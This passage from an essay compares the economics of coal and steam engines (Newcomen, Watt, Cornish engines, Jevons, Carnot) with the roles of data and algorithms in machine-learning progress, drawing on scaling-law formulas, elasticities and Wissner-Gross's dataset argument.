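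Other critics dispute Allen's wage figures. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that hand spinners earned little, and Judy Stephenson argued that standard figures for London builders are too high because contractors kept part of the money. These criticisms could seriously weaken Allen's account of spinning machines, whose main purpose was to save labour. They weaken his account of the steam pump less, because it depends more on cheap fuel and flooded mines.

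Gregory Clark and David Jacks raised a different problem in 2007. They found that coal mining became little more productive during the Industrial Revolution. Allen accepts this, but replies that customers paid the delivered price, and that transport often cost several times as much as the coal. He estimates that the cost of moving a ton one kilometre by sea fell from 0.033 shillings in 1695 to 0.017 in 1842, which cut the cost of the 576-kilometre voyage from Newcastle to London from about 19 shillings a ton to 10. His reply restores some of coal's importance, though he also finds that better transport changed surprisingly little about where people mined and used coal. Either way, the argument about Newcomen's engine depends on coal already being cheap at the pit, not on it getting cheaper.

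### Cornwall, where coal was dear

Lawrence's claim that the Cornish tin mines had little use for steam until Watt is true of the first few decades of steam power. Cornwall had copper and tin but no coal, which came by sea from Wales. A Newcomen engine was probably at work at the Wheal Vor tin mine by 1714, but few others followed. Pole's treatise cites a local authority as saying the county had only one engine around 1740, while Cornish Mining puts the number at about 20.

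Part of the reason was a government duty on coal that travelled by sea, which cost nearly £350 a year for a single engine, according to Pole's treatise. In 1741 Parliament let the mines reclaim it. Over the next 36 years Cornish mines put up more than sixty Newcomen engines and then rebuilt or enlarged over half of them. Some mines that had closed because of flooding could reopen. Newcomen's engine therefore became common in Cornwall a generation before Watt's arrived, and the change in the law had much of the effect that the simple story credits to the condenser.

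Cornish miners also seem to have run the engine more carefully. In a 1778 trial at Poldice mine, two Newcomen engines burned about 24 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, compared with 30 at Newcastle. Pole's treatise attributes the difference to the greater care people took where fuel was expensive. The evidence is thin, since the trial covered only two engines and came nine years after the Newcastle measurements.

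Watt's engine still made a large difference. It reached Cornwall in the late 1770s, and by 1783 only one Newcomen engine was working there, according to Cornish Mining. In 1793, seventeen Watt engines in the county had an average duty of 19.6 million, or about 8.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour.

In the rest of the country, the older, less efficient design kept selling, especially where coal was cheap. In *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain*, Nuvolari and colleagues count 616 Newcomen engines and 479 Watt engines built between 1775 and 1800. By 1800 Northumberland, on the north-eastern coalfield, had installed 163 Newcomen engines and only 20 Watt engines, while Cornwall had installed 75 Newcomen and 56 Watt engines. The paper's statistical analysis found that counties had about 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines for each extra shilling in the price of a ton of coal, but that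 the price had no clear effect on the number of Watt engines.

Watt's royalties also slowed the spread of his engine. He and his business partner, the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, used their patent to charge Cornish mines a third of the money they saved on fuel. If a Newcomen engine burns 30 pounds of coal and a Watt engine burns 12.5 for the same work, the royalty equals the price of another 5.8 pounds. The owner in effect pays for 18.3 pounds, so running a Watt engine costs as much as running a Newcomen engine at the pithead once coal reaches 1.6 times the pithead price. Without the royalty, coal could reach 2.4 times that price.

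According to Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001), Boulton and Watt refused to license the condenser, and their patent was broad enough to block rivals such as Jonathan Hornblower, who had built a two-cylinder engine in 1781. Some mines put up "pirate" engines and fought the patent in court, but they lost in 1799. The patent expired a year later, and Cornish mines stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt.

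At first the mine owners were glad not to pay the royalty and let their engines deteriorate. In 1811 a group of mine managers began to publish *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly report on the design, operation and duty of each engine. Everyone could see whose engine was best and copy it. At about the same time the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure pumping engine. He did not patent it, and others improved the design step by step. Between 1821 and 1844 the average duty rose from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the best engines passed 100 million.

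Mine investors and engineers had good reasons to share this information. Investors usually owned shares in several mines, so they gained when every engine in the district improved. Engineers worked from one contract to the next, and a good score in the *Reporter* brought them more work. No theory could predict which design would do best, so other people's results were very useful. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* found that Cornwall accounted for 9.4% of British steam engine patents up to 1812 but only 0.9% from 1813 to 1852, when its engineers led the field. When one of them, Arthur Woolf, tried to charge royalties on his patented engine, most mines waited for the patent to run out.

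It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reports, because high-pressure steam arrived at almost the same time and would probably have raised the duty anyway. But the most efficient engines clearly came from a district where fuel was expensive. Britain's cheap coal made the first engine worth building, and Cornwall's expensive coal then gave engineers a much stronger reason to make it efficient. If the comparison with data holds, the large internet companies would be a natural place for a wasteful algorithm to start, but someone elsewhere would be more likely to find its replacement.

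### High pressure, railways and factories

High-pressure steam saves fuel because it can expand. In Watt's early engines, steam flowed into the cylinder for the whole stroke. A Cornish engine let in steam at high pressure for only the first part of the stroke and then closed the valve. That steam then expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way, so the engine did more work with the same amount of steam.

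Trevithick's first high-pressure engines, built around 1800, did not save fuel in this way. They blew the used steam into the air instead of condensing it. Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850* puts their coal consumption about 25% above that of Watt's engine. But they were small and cheap, because they needed no condenser, air pump or heavy beam. This made it possible to put an engine on wheels.

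Railways therefore owe much more to high pressure than to the separate condenser, although Lawrence credits the condenser. The early locomotives also ran where coal was cheap. George Stephenson built his first for a colliery in 1814, and the railway he opened in 1825 linked collieries in County Durham to the port of Stockton. Coal mines were the first customers for these inefficient engines, as they had been for Newcomen's. Fuel efficiency can help a technology spread, but lightness mattered more for locomotives.

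Factories are a more mixed case. A Watt engine first powered a cotton mill in 1785, after Watt and others had found ways to turn the up-and-down motion of the beam into rotation. By 1800 Boulton and Watt had sold 308 engines to drive machinery, so the condenser helped bring steam into factories. But water wheels remained cheaper in many places. In 1830, more than sixty years after Watt's patent, steam and water each supplied about 160,000 horsepower in Britain. By 1870 steam supplied 2.06 million horsepower and water 230,000.

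High-pressure steam caused part of this change, but the mills adopted it late. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009) note in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* that engineers everywhere immediately discussed the Cornish savings, yet Lancashire stayed with Watt's low-pressure design. One obstacle was the boiler. According to Crafts, high pressure did not pay in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s.

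Cheap coal was probably another reason for Lancashire mill owners to ignore the Cornish engine. Cutting consumption from 12.5 to 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour saves about ten tons a year for each horsepower if the engine runs for 3,000 hours. At Lancashire's price of 4 shillings a ton, this was worth £2. Welsh coal cost about 12 shillings a ton before shipping to Cornwall, so the same saving was worth more than £6 there.

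### The theory of heat came later

Yann LeCun's claim that the steam engine came before its theory is true of the theory of heat but not of the physics of air. Newcomen's engine applied the recent finding that air has weight, without which he could not have expected the engine to run. But nobody understood how heat turned into work. Engineers thought of the engine as driven by vapour pressure, which gave them no reason to expect high pressure to save so much fuel.

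The heat theory of the time misled some engineers. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer told the Institution of Civil Engineers that the Cornish results must be wrong because they exceeded the limits nature had set for steam. He relied on the caloric theory, which treated heat as a kind of fluid. A year later Robert Armstrong, a defender of Lancashire's methods, called the Cornish figures "gross exaggerations", but the figures came from measurements and were correct.

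According to Crafts, the theory of heat explained the value of high pressure only after 1850. Engineers then put much more effort into raising it, and the maximum pressure in textile mills went from 60 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 200 in 1900. The central result goes back to the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who published it in 1824 but had few readers at first. In its modern form, it sets a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

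$$\text{maximum efficiency} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

The temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K), the limit on efficiency is 16%. High pressure raises the limit because the steam is hotter. At 200 pounds per square inch, steam is at about 195°C and the limit is 33%.

An engine that burns 30 pounds of good coal per horsepower-hour is about 0.7% efficient, and one that burns 2 pounds is about 10% efficient. An engineer who knew Carnot's formula for an engine's maximum efficiency could therefore see that Newcomen's engine wasted nearly all of the work its steam could have done, and that even the best engines of 1900 had room to improve. Nobody knows a comparable limit on how little text a language model could learn from.

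### Jevons and the demand for coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. Some people at the time worried that the country would run out of cheap coal, and others replied that better engines would make it last. Jevons reasoned that efficient engines make power cheaper, so people find more uses for it. He noted that the earliest steam pump, Thomas Savery's, had burned hardly any of Britain's coal because it was too wasteful for people to use. Scottish ironmakers, he added, had cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron by more than two thirds, but their total coal use had risen tenfold between 1830 and 1863.

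Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds to cost, which economists measure by the elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$. If the cost of power falls by 1%, people use about $\varepsilon$% more of it. Suppose that fuel is the only cost, so power costs $c \times p$, and that the price of coal, $p$, stays the same. The amount of power that people use is then proportional to $(cp)^{-\varepsilon}$, and the coal they burn is

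$$\text{coal} = c \times \text{power} \propto c^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

A fall in $c$ raises total coal use when $\varepsilon$ is above 1 and lowers it when $\varepsilon$ is below 1. For example, an engine that needs half as much coal halves the cost of power. With an elasticity of 2, people use four times as much power and twice as much coal. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use 1.4 times as much power and about 30% less coal.

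Fuel is never the only cost of power, so the condition is stricter. If fuel makes up a share $s$ of that cost, a small gain in efficiency raises coal use only when $\varepsilon \times s$ is above 1. If fuel is half the cost, the elasticity must be above 2. If extra demand raised the price of coal, that would also limit the increase in its use. By the same reasoning, a more data-efficient algorithm could make developers want either more data or less.

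Crafts's figures allow a rough check on Jevons. Suppose that the typical engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in 1830, 5 in 1870 and 2 in 1907, and that engines ran for similar hours at each date. Between 1830 and 1870, the period in which Jevons was writing, steam power grew almost thirteenfold, so the coal it used grew about fivefold, while the British economy grew only about 2.6-fold. Between 1870 and 1907, steam power grew 4.7-fold and its coal use 1.9-fold, slightly less than the economy, which roughly doubled.

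These figures are consistent with a strong Jevons effect before 1870 and a weaker one afterwards, but they don't prove either. Coal use would have grown somewhat even without better engines, because the population rose and transport became cheaper. Engines also became cheaper to buy, falling from £60 per horsepower in 1830 to £25 in 1870 by Crafts's figures. That would have increased the demand for coal even if engines had become no more efficient.

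## What counts as data, what counts as an algorithm, and what "scarcer" means

Jevons could measure coal in tons and an engine's efficiency in pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and the fuel was clearly distinct from the machine. In machine learning, it is often unclear whether an improvement belongs to the data or to the algorithm. The word "scarcer" is also ambiguous. People use it to mean that an input contributed more to past progress, that more of it would help most now, or that it will be harder to increase.

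### One hospital, three answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital trains a model to read scans. In 2020 it had 1,000 scans and an old algorithm, and the model got 60% of diagnoses right. By 2026 it had 100,000 scans and a new algorithm, and the model got 80% right. The engineers also try the old algorithm on all the scans and the new one on the first 1,000:

| | 1,000 scans | 100,000 scans |
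|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 60% | 75% |
| New algorithm | 62% | 80% |

Data contributed more to this progress. The extra scans alone add 15 points, and the new algorithm alone adds 2. The other 3 points appear only when the hospital has both, so the split depends on which is counted first. The scans get 15 points if counted first and 18 if counted second. Averaging over the two orders gives the scans 16.5 points and the algorithm 3.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in an earlier study of image recognition.

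Now suppose that doubling the scans again would raise the score to 81%, while a training method from another hospital would raise it to 86%. The algorithm now has the higher marginal value, meaning that improving it raises the score more when everything else stays fixed. But data is harder to increase, because the hospital gathers only 10,000 scans a year and would need ten years to double them, while two engineers could install the new method in six months.

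The hospital should install the method, even though data drove its past progress and is the harder input to increase. Economists usually call an input scarce when people would pay a lot for more of it and can't easily get it. Neither input is scarce for the hospital by that standard, because more scans would hardly help and the method is easy to get. Similarly, Lawrence's argument starts from the claim that data drove the successes up to 2016. Even if that claim is entirely right, data could still have been the less scarce input by then.

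Comparing marginal values also requires a common unit, since one more scan is not comparable with one more idea. Economists solve this problem with elasticities, which compare percentage changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses them for the inputs to AI. Comparing the effects of doubling each input serves the same purpose.

It is harder to say when an algorithm has become twice as good. Anson Ho points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that the measured speed of progress in image recognition can differ tenfold depending on the level of performance researchers choose. The direction of the comparison may also matter, because the extra compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 algorithms may not equal the compute that the 2024 algorithms would save in matching the 2020 ones.

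### Complements and substitutes

Whether plenty of one input can make up for a lack of another depends on how the two combine. Economists often describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) traces to Robert Solow in 1956. If $A$ is the quality of the algorithm, $D$ is the amount of data and both have equal weight, output is

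$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}D^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes $Y = \sqrt{AD}$.

Suppose that the algorithm lags far behind the data, with $A = 10$ and $D = 100$:

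| Elasticity of substitution | Output now | Output with the data doubled | Output with the algorithm doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 18.2 | 19.0 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 31.6 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 43.3 | 74.9 | 52.4 |

When the inputs are complements, the lagging one limits output. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited data would raise output only to 20, which is less than the developer would get by doubling the algorithm. When the inputs are substitutes, the abundant one can replace the other, and doubling it raises output more because there is more of it to double. Which input is better to improve therefore depends on the elasticity, which nobody can determine from the stocks of data and algorithms alone.

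The elasticity of substitution is hard to estimate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it for compute and human labour in AI research. One version of their model gave 2.58, which makes the two easy to substitute. Another gave about −0.10, which is too close to zero to distinguish from no substitution. For training data, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, find signs of both relationships and say nobody has yet established the elasticities.

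### What a doubling is worth in a language model

For the quantity of text and the size of the model, researchers do have a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a curve to the results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the curve again:

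$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{T^{0.3658}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of training tokens. $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The constant is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The middle term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the last term is the loss added by finite training data.

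Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to build a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

$$L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974$$

A loss of 1.974 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.9% for the correct token, and the floor of 1.8172 to about 16.2%. Three changes then have nearly the same effect:

- Doubling the data to 2.8 trillion tokens cuts the last term by 22%, and the loss falls to 1.957. By the rule $C \approx 6NT$, training takes twice the compute.
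- Doubling the model to 140 billion parameters cuts the middle term by 21%, and the loss falls to 1.956. This also takes twice the compute.
- An algorithm that makes each token count twice has the same effect on the loss as doubling the data, but takes no extra compute if each step costs the same as before.

Ho and colleagues treat such an algorithm as an increase in "effective data", which is the actual number of tokens multiplied by an efficiency factor. The developer could also use the algorithm to reach the old loss with half the tokens and half the compute, which would double compute efficiency.

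A fuel-saving steam engine works the same way, because the work it does equals the pounds of coal it burns times the work it gets from each pound. Doubling either one doubles the work. If an algorithm multiplies data like this, doubling data efficiency is worth as much as doubling the data, before counting compute. The useful question is then which one is cheaper to double, rather than which has the higher marginal value.

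The balance between data and model size is another matter. It depends on how the developer has split the compute, as the same formula shows for three models:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Fall in loss from doubling the data | Fall in loss from doubling the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.017 | 0.017 |
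| The K2 Team's dense model (2026) | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 0.006 | 0.023 |

Gopher, a language model, would have gained nearly three times as much from more data as from a larger model. The web had more text available, but Gopher's developers followed an earlier rule that put most new compute into model size. Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size trained with the same compute on over four times as much text, beat Gopher by more than 7 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the advice to increase model size and data together.

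The K2 Team's dense model is at the other extreme, with almost 700 tokens per parameter compared with Chinchilla's 20. A small model is cheaper to run, which can justify training it for much longer than the Chinchilla formula recommends. After that much training, more text of the same kind adds little, so Gopher's shortage of data was partly a result of how it was designed.

Small errors in the constants can also make one input look scarcer than it is. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, doubling Chinchilla's data would cut the loss by 0.025 and doubling the model would cut it by 0.018, so data would look scarcer. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants and traced the difference mainly to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Their estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03, which is larger than the effect of doubling either input at Chinchilla's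 size. But the floor is the same before and after a doubling, so it cancels out of the comparison.

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, turn the formula into an elasticity of substitution between model size and data. When the two exponents both equal $\alpha$, it is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

The elasticity of substitution between model size and data is about 0.76 with the original constants and about 0.74 with the refitted ones, so the two are complements, though not extreme ones. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) calls the relationship between compute and data "strict structural complementarity", because the loss has a floor when the data stay fixed. That floor exists, but making Chinchilla infinitely large without adding data would still lower its loss from 1.974 to 1.892, about half of the possible improvement.

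The formula adds the two penalties as if they were independent, which is a weakness here. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Skaling* on more than 400 training runs and found that raising model size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. The formula was accurate for balanced models but off by several percent for the most unbalanced ones, which is more than any of the changes in the table. The figures for Gopher and the K2 Team's model are therefore rough, although the lagging input very probably has the higher marginal value in both. The correction in *Skaling* raises the sum of the two penalties to a further power. Hao and Merrill's formula for the elasticity still holds, but with different fitted exponents, because the correction changes how far the loss falls and not which combinations of model size and data give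 equal losses.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

The $T$ in the formula counts tokens, but a developer who needs "more data" may need something that a count can't capture. Forethought, crediting Herbie Bradley, separates three kinds of shortage:

- **Quantity** is more of the same kind of data, such as more encyclopedia articles like those the developer already has.
- **Quality** is better examples of the same skills, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems.
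- **Coverage** is examples of skills that were missing, such as a recording of someone building a financial model in a spreadsheet when the existing data contain only finished spreadsheets.

For the straight line from the first section, suppose that every measurement so far is at $x = 1$ and contains some random noise. Taking more measurements there adds quantity, and using a better instrument adds quality. These can replace each other, because averaging a hundred measurements reduces the noise as much as taking one measurement with an instrument ten times as precise. A measurement at $x = 3$ adds coverage, and no number of measurements at $x = 1$ can replace it.

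Text quality changes the scaling formula. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the developer DeepSeek that better text favours a lower ratio of tokens to parameters. A developer who improves the text should therefore use a larger share of any new compute to enlarge the model, and would misjudge the value of extra tokens by using constants from poorer text.

Missing coverage hardly shows up in the formula. Suppose that one token in a million concerns a certain skill and that a lack of examples raises the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss rises by only 0.000002, which is thousands of times smaller than the drop from doubling Chinchilla's data. A developer who watched only the average would miss a gap that a customer who needed the skill would notice at once.

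*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) uses this to explain why AI is much better at some jobs than others. It assumes that cheaper compute and better algorithms help with all tasks about equally, so the differences come from how much data exists for each task. That assumption is too simple, because reinforcement learning helps most where a program can check the answer, so better algorithms also help some tasks more than others. But the main point holds. Data can be plentiful for programming and scarce for factory maintenance at the same time, as coal was cheap in Newcastle and expensive in Cornwall.

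### Where data ends and the algorithm begins

One way to tell an algorithm from data is to see whether it still works on a new subject. Forethought's example is AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind. Its learning algorithm can master both chess and Go, but a network it trained on chess plays Go badly. This test works less well on several techniques developers now rely on.

A classifier that filters web pages could count as either data or an algorithm. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* counts filtering as data. It compares a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had voted up, with a 2025 collection selected partly by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model. But a classifier is also a program, and the method works on any large body of text, so an engineer could reasonably call it an algorithm. The choice affects who seems likely to benefit.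 In most measurements filtering looks like a gain in data efficiency, yet it helps only people who have more text than they need. An internet company can discard three quarters of the web, but a clinic with 600 patient records needs all of them. In this respect filtering is more like sorting coal at the pithead, which requires coal to spare, than like Watt's condenser, which let an engine do the same work with less coal.

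Synthetic data raises a different problem because models train on it like any other text, but a procedure generates it, often without anyone recording anything new about the world. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe it as a way for firms to substitute compute for data, though not a full replacement for varied real-world examples of unusual cases. If synthetic text counts as data, then K2-Horizon's 10 trillion synthetic tokens increased the supply, which can grow as fast as developers can buy chips. If only recordings of people and the world count, the supply stayed the same and developers found an algorithm that gets more out of it. Forecasters who define data differently could therefore disagree about whether it is running out, even if they agree on all the facts.

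In distillation, a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. This looks like a 33-fold gain in compute efficiency. A researcher could credit the large model's outputs, which are data, or the training method, which is an algorithm, but much of the gain comes from the compute used to train the large model, which the usual count leaves out. A developer who trains BERT once and then ten small models uses 1.3 times BERT's compute, while training ten separate BERTs would take 10 times, so the true gain is 7.7-fold. With only one small model to train, there is no gain. Distillation also does little to improve the best models, so an estimate that includes it can exaggerate how fast they are improving.

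AlphaZero's training games are harder still to classify. Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaZero used no human games. It trained on games it played against itself, which came from the rules, a learning algorithm and compute. Self-play can replace recorded data only where someone can write down the rules, so even if it counts as an algorithm, it doesn't show that a good enough algorithm can do without data in every field. The rules of Go let a computer work out exactly what each move does and who has won, with little computation, but no program can work out exactly how a treatment will affect a patient with a rare disease.

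Reinforcement learning environments can also be counted as either data or algorithms. Epoch AI counts spending on them as a cost of data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) lists the switch to reinforcement learning with checkable answers among the few important algorithmic advances of recent years, but adds that it depends vitally on the datasets. Both descriptions are fair, but they suggest different next steps. A developer should hire researchers if the gains came mainly from the method, and people to build more tasks if they came mainly from the tasks. Anyone can copy a published training method, while each new field needs its own tasks and trustworthy scores, often from experts. An environment can also run out in a way that text doesn't. The model learns nothing more from a task once it succeeds at every attempt, because the training procedure has no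 better attempts to favour.

It is least confusing to call whatever a model trains on "data", no matter who or what made it, and to call the procedure for making, choosing and learning from it the "algorithm". A better filter for training data is then an algorithm that works by improving the data. Researchers who measure the filter's effect by swapping one dataset for another will attribute it to data, while those who look at what engineers invented will attribute it to algorithms. Some of the disagreement about which input has mattered more comes only from this difference in classification.

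### Data and ideas can be used again

A steam engine burns coal whenever it runs, but a model needs its training data only while developers are building it. In this respect the data is more like the iron in the engine than the coal. Running the model takes compute and electricity.

Saving coal cut the cost of every hour of an engine's work, while the cost of a dataset is spread over every use of the model. If a dataset costs $10 million and people use the model a billion times, it adds one cent to the cost of each use. If they use it 10,000 times, it adds $1,000. Data for a rare disease is expensive per use because patients are hard to find and there are few later uses to share the cost.

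Data is also nonrival, meaning one developer's use leaves just as much for the next. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add, however, that owners can restrict access to data, though only partly because copies are easy to make, and that wide use can spoil data in practice. For example, if a test's questions leak into training text, a model may remember the answers, and the test stops measuring ability. A dataset that gives one company an advantage also loses some of its value to that company when rivals get it.

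Developers can also train a single model on the same text several times, but the model learns less from each repetition than it would from fresh text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on less text than their corpus contained, so the $T$ in their formula stands for fresh tokens. A developer who repeats a trillion tokens four times can't set $T$ to four trillion and expect the loss the formula predicts.

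Ideas for better algorithms are nonrival as well, and they don't lose value with repeated use. After Hoffmann and colleagues published their advice on balancing data and model size, every developer could follow it for free. But a company can keep an idea secret, as most leading developers now do. Either input can therefore be scarce for one developer and plentiful for another, regardless of the total amount in the world. Cornwall had no coal in the ground, whereas a laboratory without good data or a good algorithm may only need permission to use somebody else's.

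Secrecy probably protects data for longer than it protects ideas. An engineer who changes jobs can leave a company's files behind but will still remember which training methods worked. Other researchers can also discover the same method, but they can't recreate a hospital's patient records.

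## The argument that breakthroughs wait for datasets

Lawrence and the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross both credited AI's successes mainly to data in 2016. Wissner-Gross went through thirty years of well-known AI results and found that they combined old algorithms with fairly new datasets. He suggested that a lack of data had delayed the breakthroughs. Researchers had been collecting evidence for a similar view since 2001, mostly by giving the same algorithm far more examples.

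### Simple methods with far more data

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) wanted to improve a grammar checker, and first tried giving existing algorithms more text instead of designing a better one. The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". The program hid the word in edited text and guessed it from the words around it. The original text supplied the right answer, so nobody had to label anything.

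Researchers at the time usually trained such programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill collected a billion and tried four learning algorithms, the simplest of which looked only at the word before and the word after. Average accuracy on ten sets of words rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in text and was still rising at a billion words. For "among" and "between", accuracy went from 81.8% with a million words to 90.2% with a billion, which nearly halved the errors.

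A cleverer method could also lose its advantage as the amount of text grew. A vote among three of the algorithms beat the best single one on small amounts of text but did worse on the largest. But the extra text had to come with correct answers. When Banko and Brill let the algorithms label new text themselves, accuracy at telling "among" from "between" peaked at about 83% with ten million words and then fell. They recommended more work on building large labelled collections and less on comparing algorithms on small ones, though they warned that few problems come with free labels.

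Eight years later, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira turned such results into general advice in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They wrote that a simple model with a lot of data always beats a more elaborate one with less. They used this to explain why computers had made more progress on translation and speech recognition than on many easier tasks. People translate and transcribe for a living, so many examples already exist. Their most vivid case was a program that removes an unwanted car from a photograph and fills the hole with a piece of another photograph. The same algorithm worked poorly with thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well with millions.

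"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" recommended counting actual words and short phrases, and warned against abstract representations that match no word because these are hard to learn, but today's language models depend on such representations. Google had counted the phrases in a trillion words of web text by 2006, so the text existed long before anyone had a method that could learn as much from it as today's models do.

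For images, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, used a private Google collection of 300 million pictures. A program had labelled them, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The team trained a network on samples of 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images and then adapted it to other tasks, such as finding the objects in a scene. Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of images, $D$:

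$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log_2 D$$

Each doubling therefore adds the same amount, $b$. A network first trained on ImageNet, a public collection whose standard version has 1.2 million labelled images, scored 34.3 on object detection, while one first trained on the Google collection scored 36.7. The Google collection is 250 times as large, or about eight doublings, so $b$ is roughly 0.3 points. More data kept helping, but each further point required far more of it. At that rate, another 2.4 points would take 75 billion images.

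The gain was larger than researchers had recently achieved by doubling the number of layers in another network. It also took two months of training on 50 graphics chips, and its size depended on the model. A network with 152 layers gained 3 points from the larger collection, while one with 50 layers gained 1.87. An earlier study had found that results levelled off with 100 million photographs, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to its smaller networks. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey, reports that every study it covered on such huge collections found model size to be a bottleneck. None of this work measured the gain from spending the same money on better algorithms.

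### Six breakthroughs and their dates

Wissner-Gross used dates instead of experiments. For six famous results, Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* gives the age of the main algorithm and the age of the main dataset at the time of the breakthrough:

| Breakthrough | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
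| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, including Wikipedia | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
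| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games | 2 |

The algorithms were 18 years old on average and the datasets less than 3. Wissner-Gross's explanation is that suitable algorithms often sit unused in old papers until a good dataset shows what they can do. The argument has three premises:

1. The main advances in AI combined old algorithms with new datasets.
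2. An advance waits for whichever input arrives last.
3. These advances are typical of AI progress in general.

If all three are true, building datasets should bring the next breakthrough sooner than designing algorithms. Wissner-Gross thought it might be ten times faster.

The first premise depends heavily on how he dated the algorithms and datasets. In five of the six cases, the breakthrough used a "variant" of the old algorithm, but he counted from the original. GoogLeNet's 22-layer design was new in 2014, and DeepMind had introduced its method of combining Q-learning with a deep network only two years before the Atari result. By contrast, he dated Watson's documents from their latest update, although Wikipedia was ten years old by then. Changing just those three dates gives averages of 10.5 years for algorithms and about 4 for datasets.

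Wissner-Gross could fairly reply that the datasets are still newer than the algorithms. If people could adapt an old algorithm within a few years of getting the right data, then the data was what they had lacked. This is plausible for GoogLeNet, which its designers built for a competition based on ImageNet. It is harder to check for the other breakthroughs, because nobody knows how many other adaptations researchers tried without success.

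### Why the newest input may not be the missing one

A dataset can be new because somebody built it for an algorithm that was nearly ready. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as the breakthrough, which suggests that it already had software good enough to justify collecting the text. The dataset then arrives last even if it was easy to make. General methods also tend to be older than the data people use for a particular task. By Wissner-Gross's method, the missing input for the steam pump of 1712 was the engine, since people had burned coal for centuries, but Allen argues that cheap coal made the engine worth developing.

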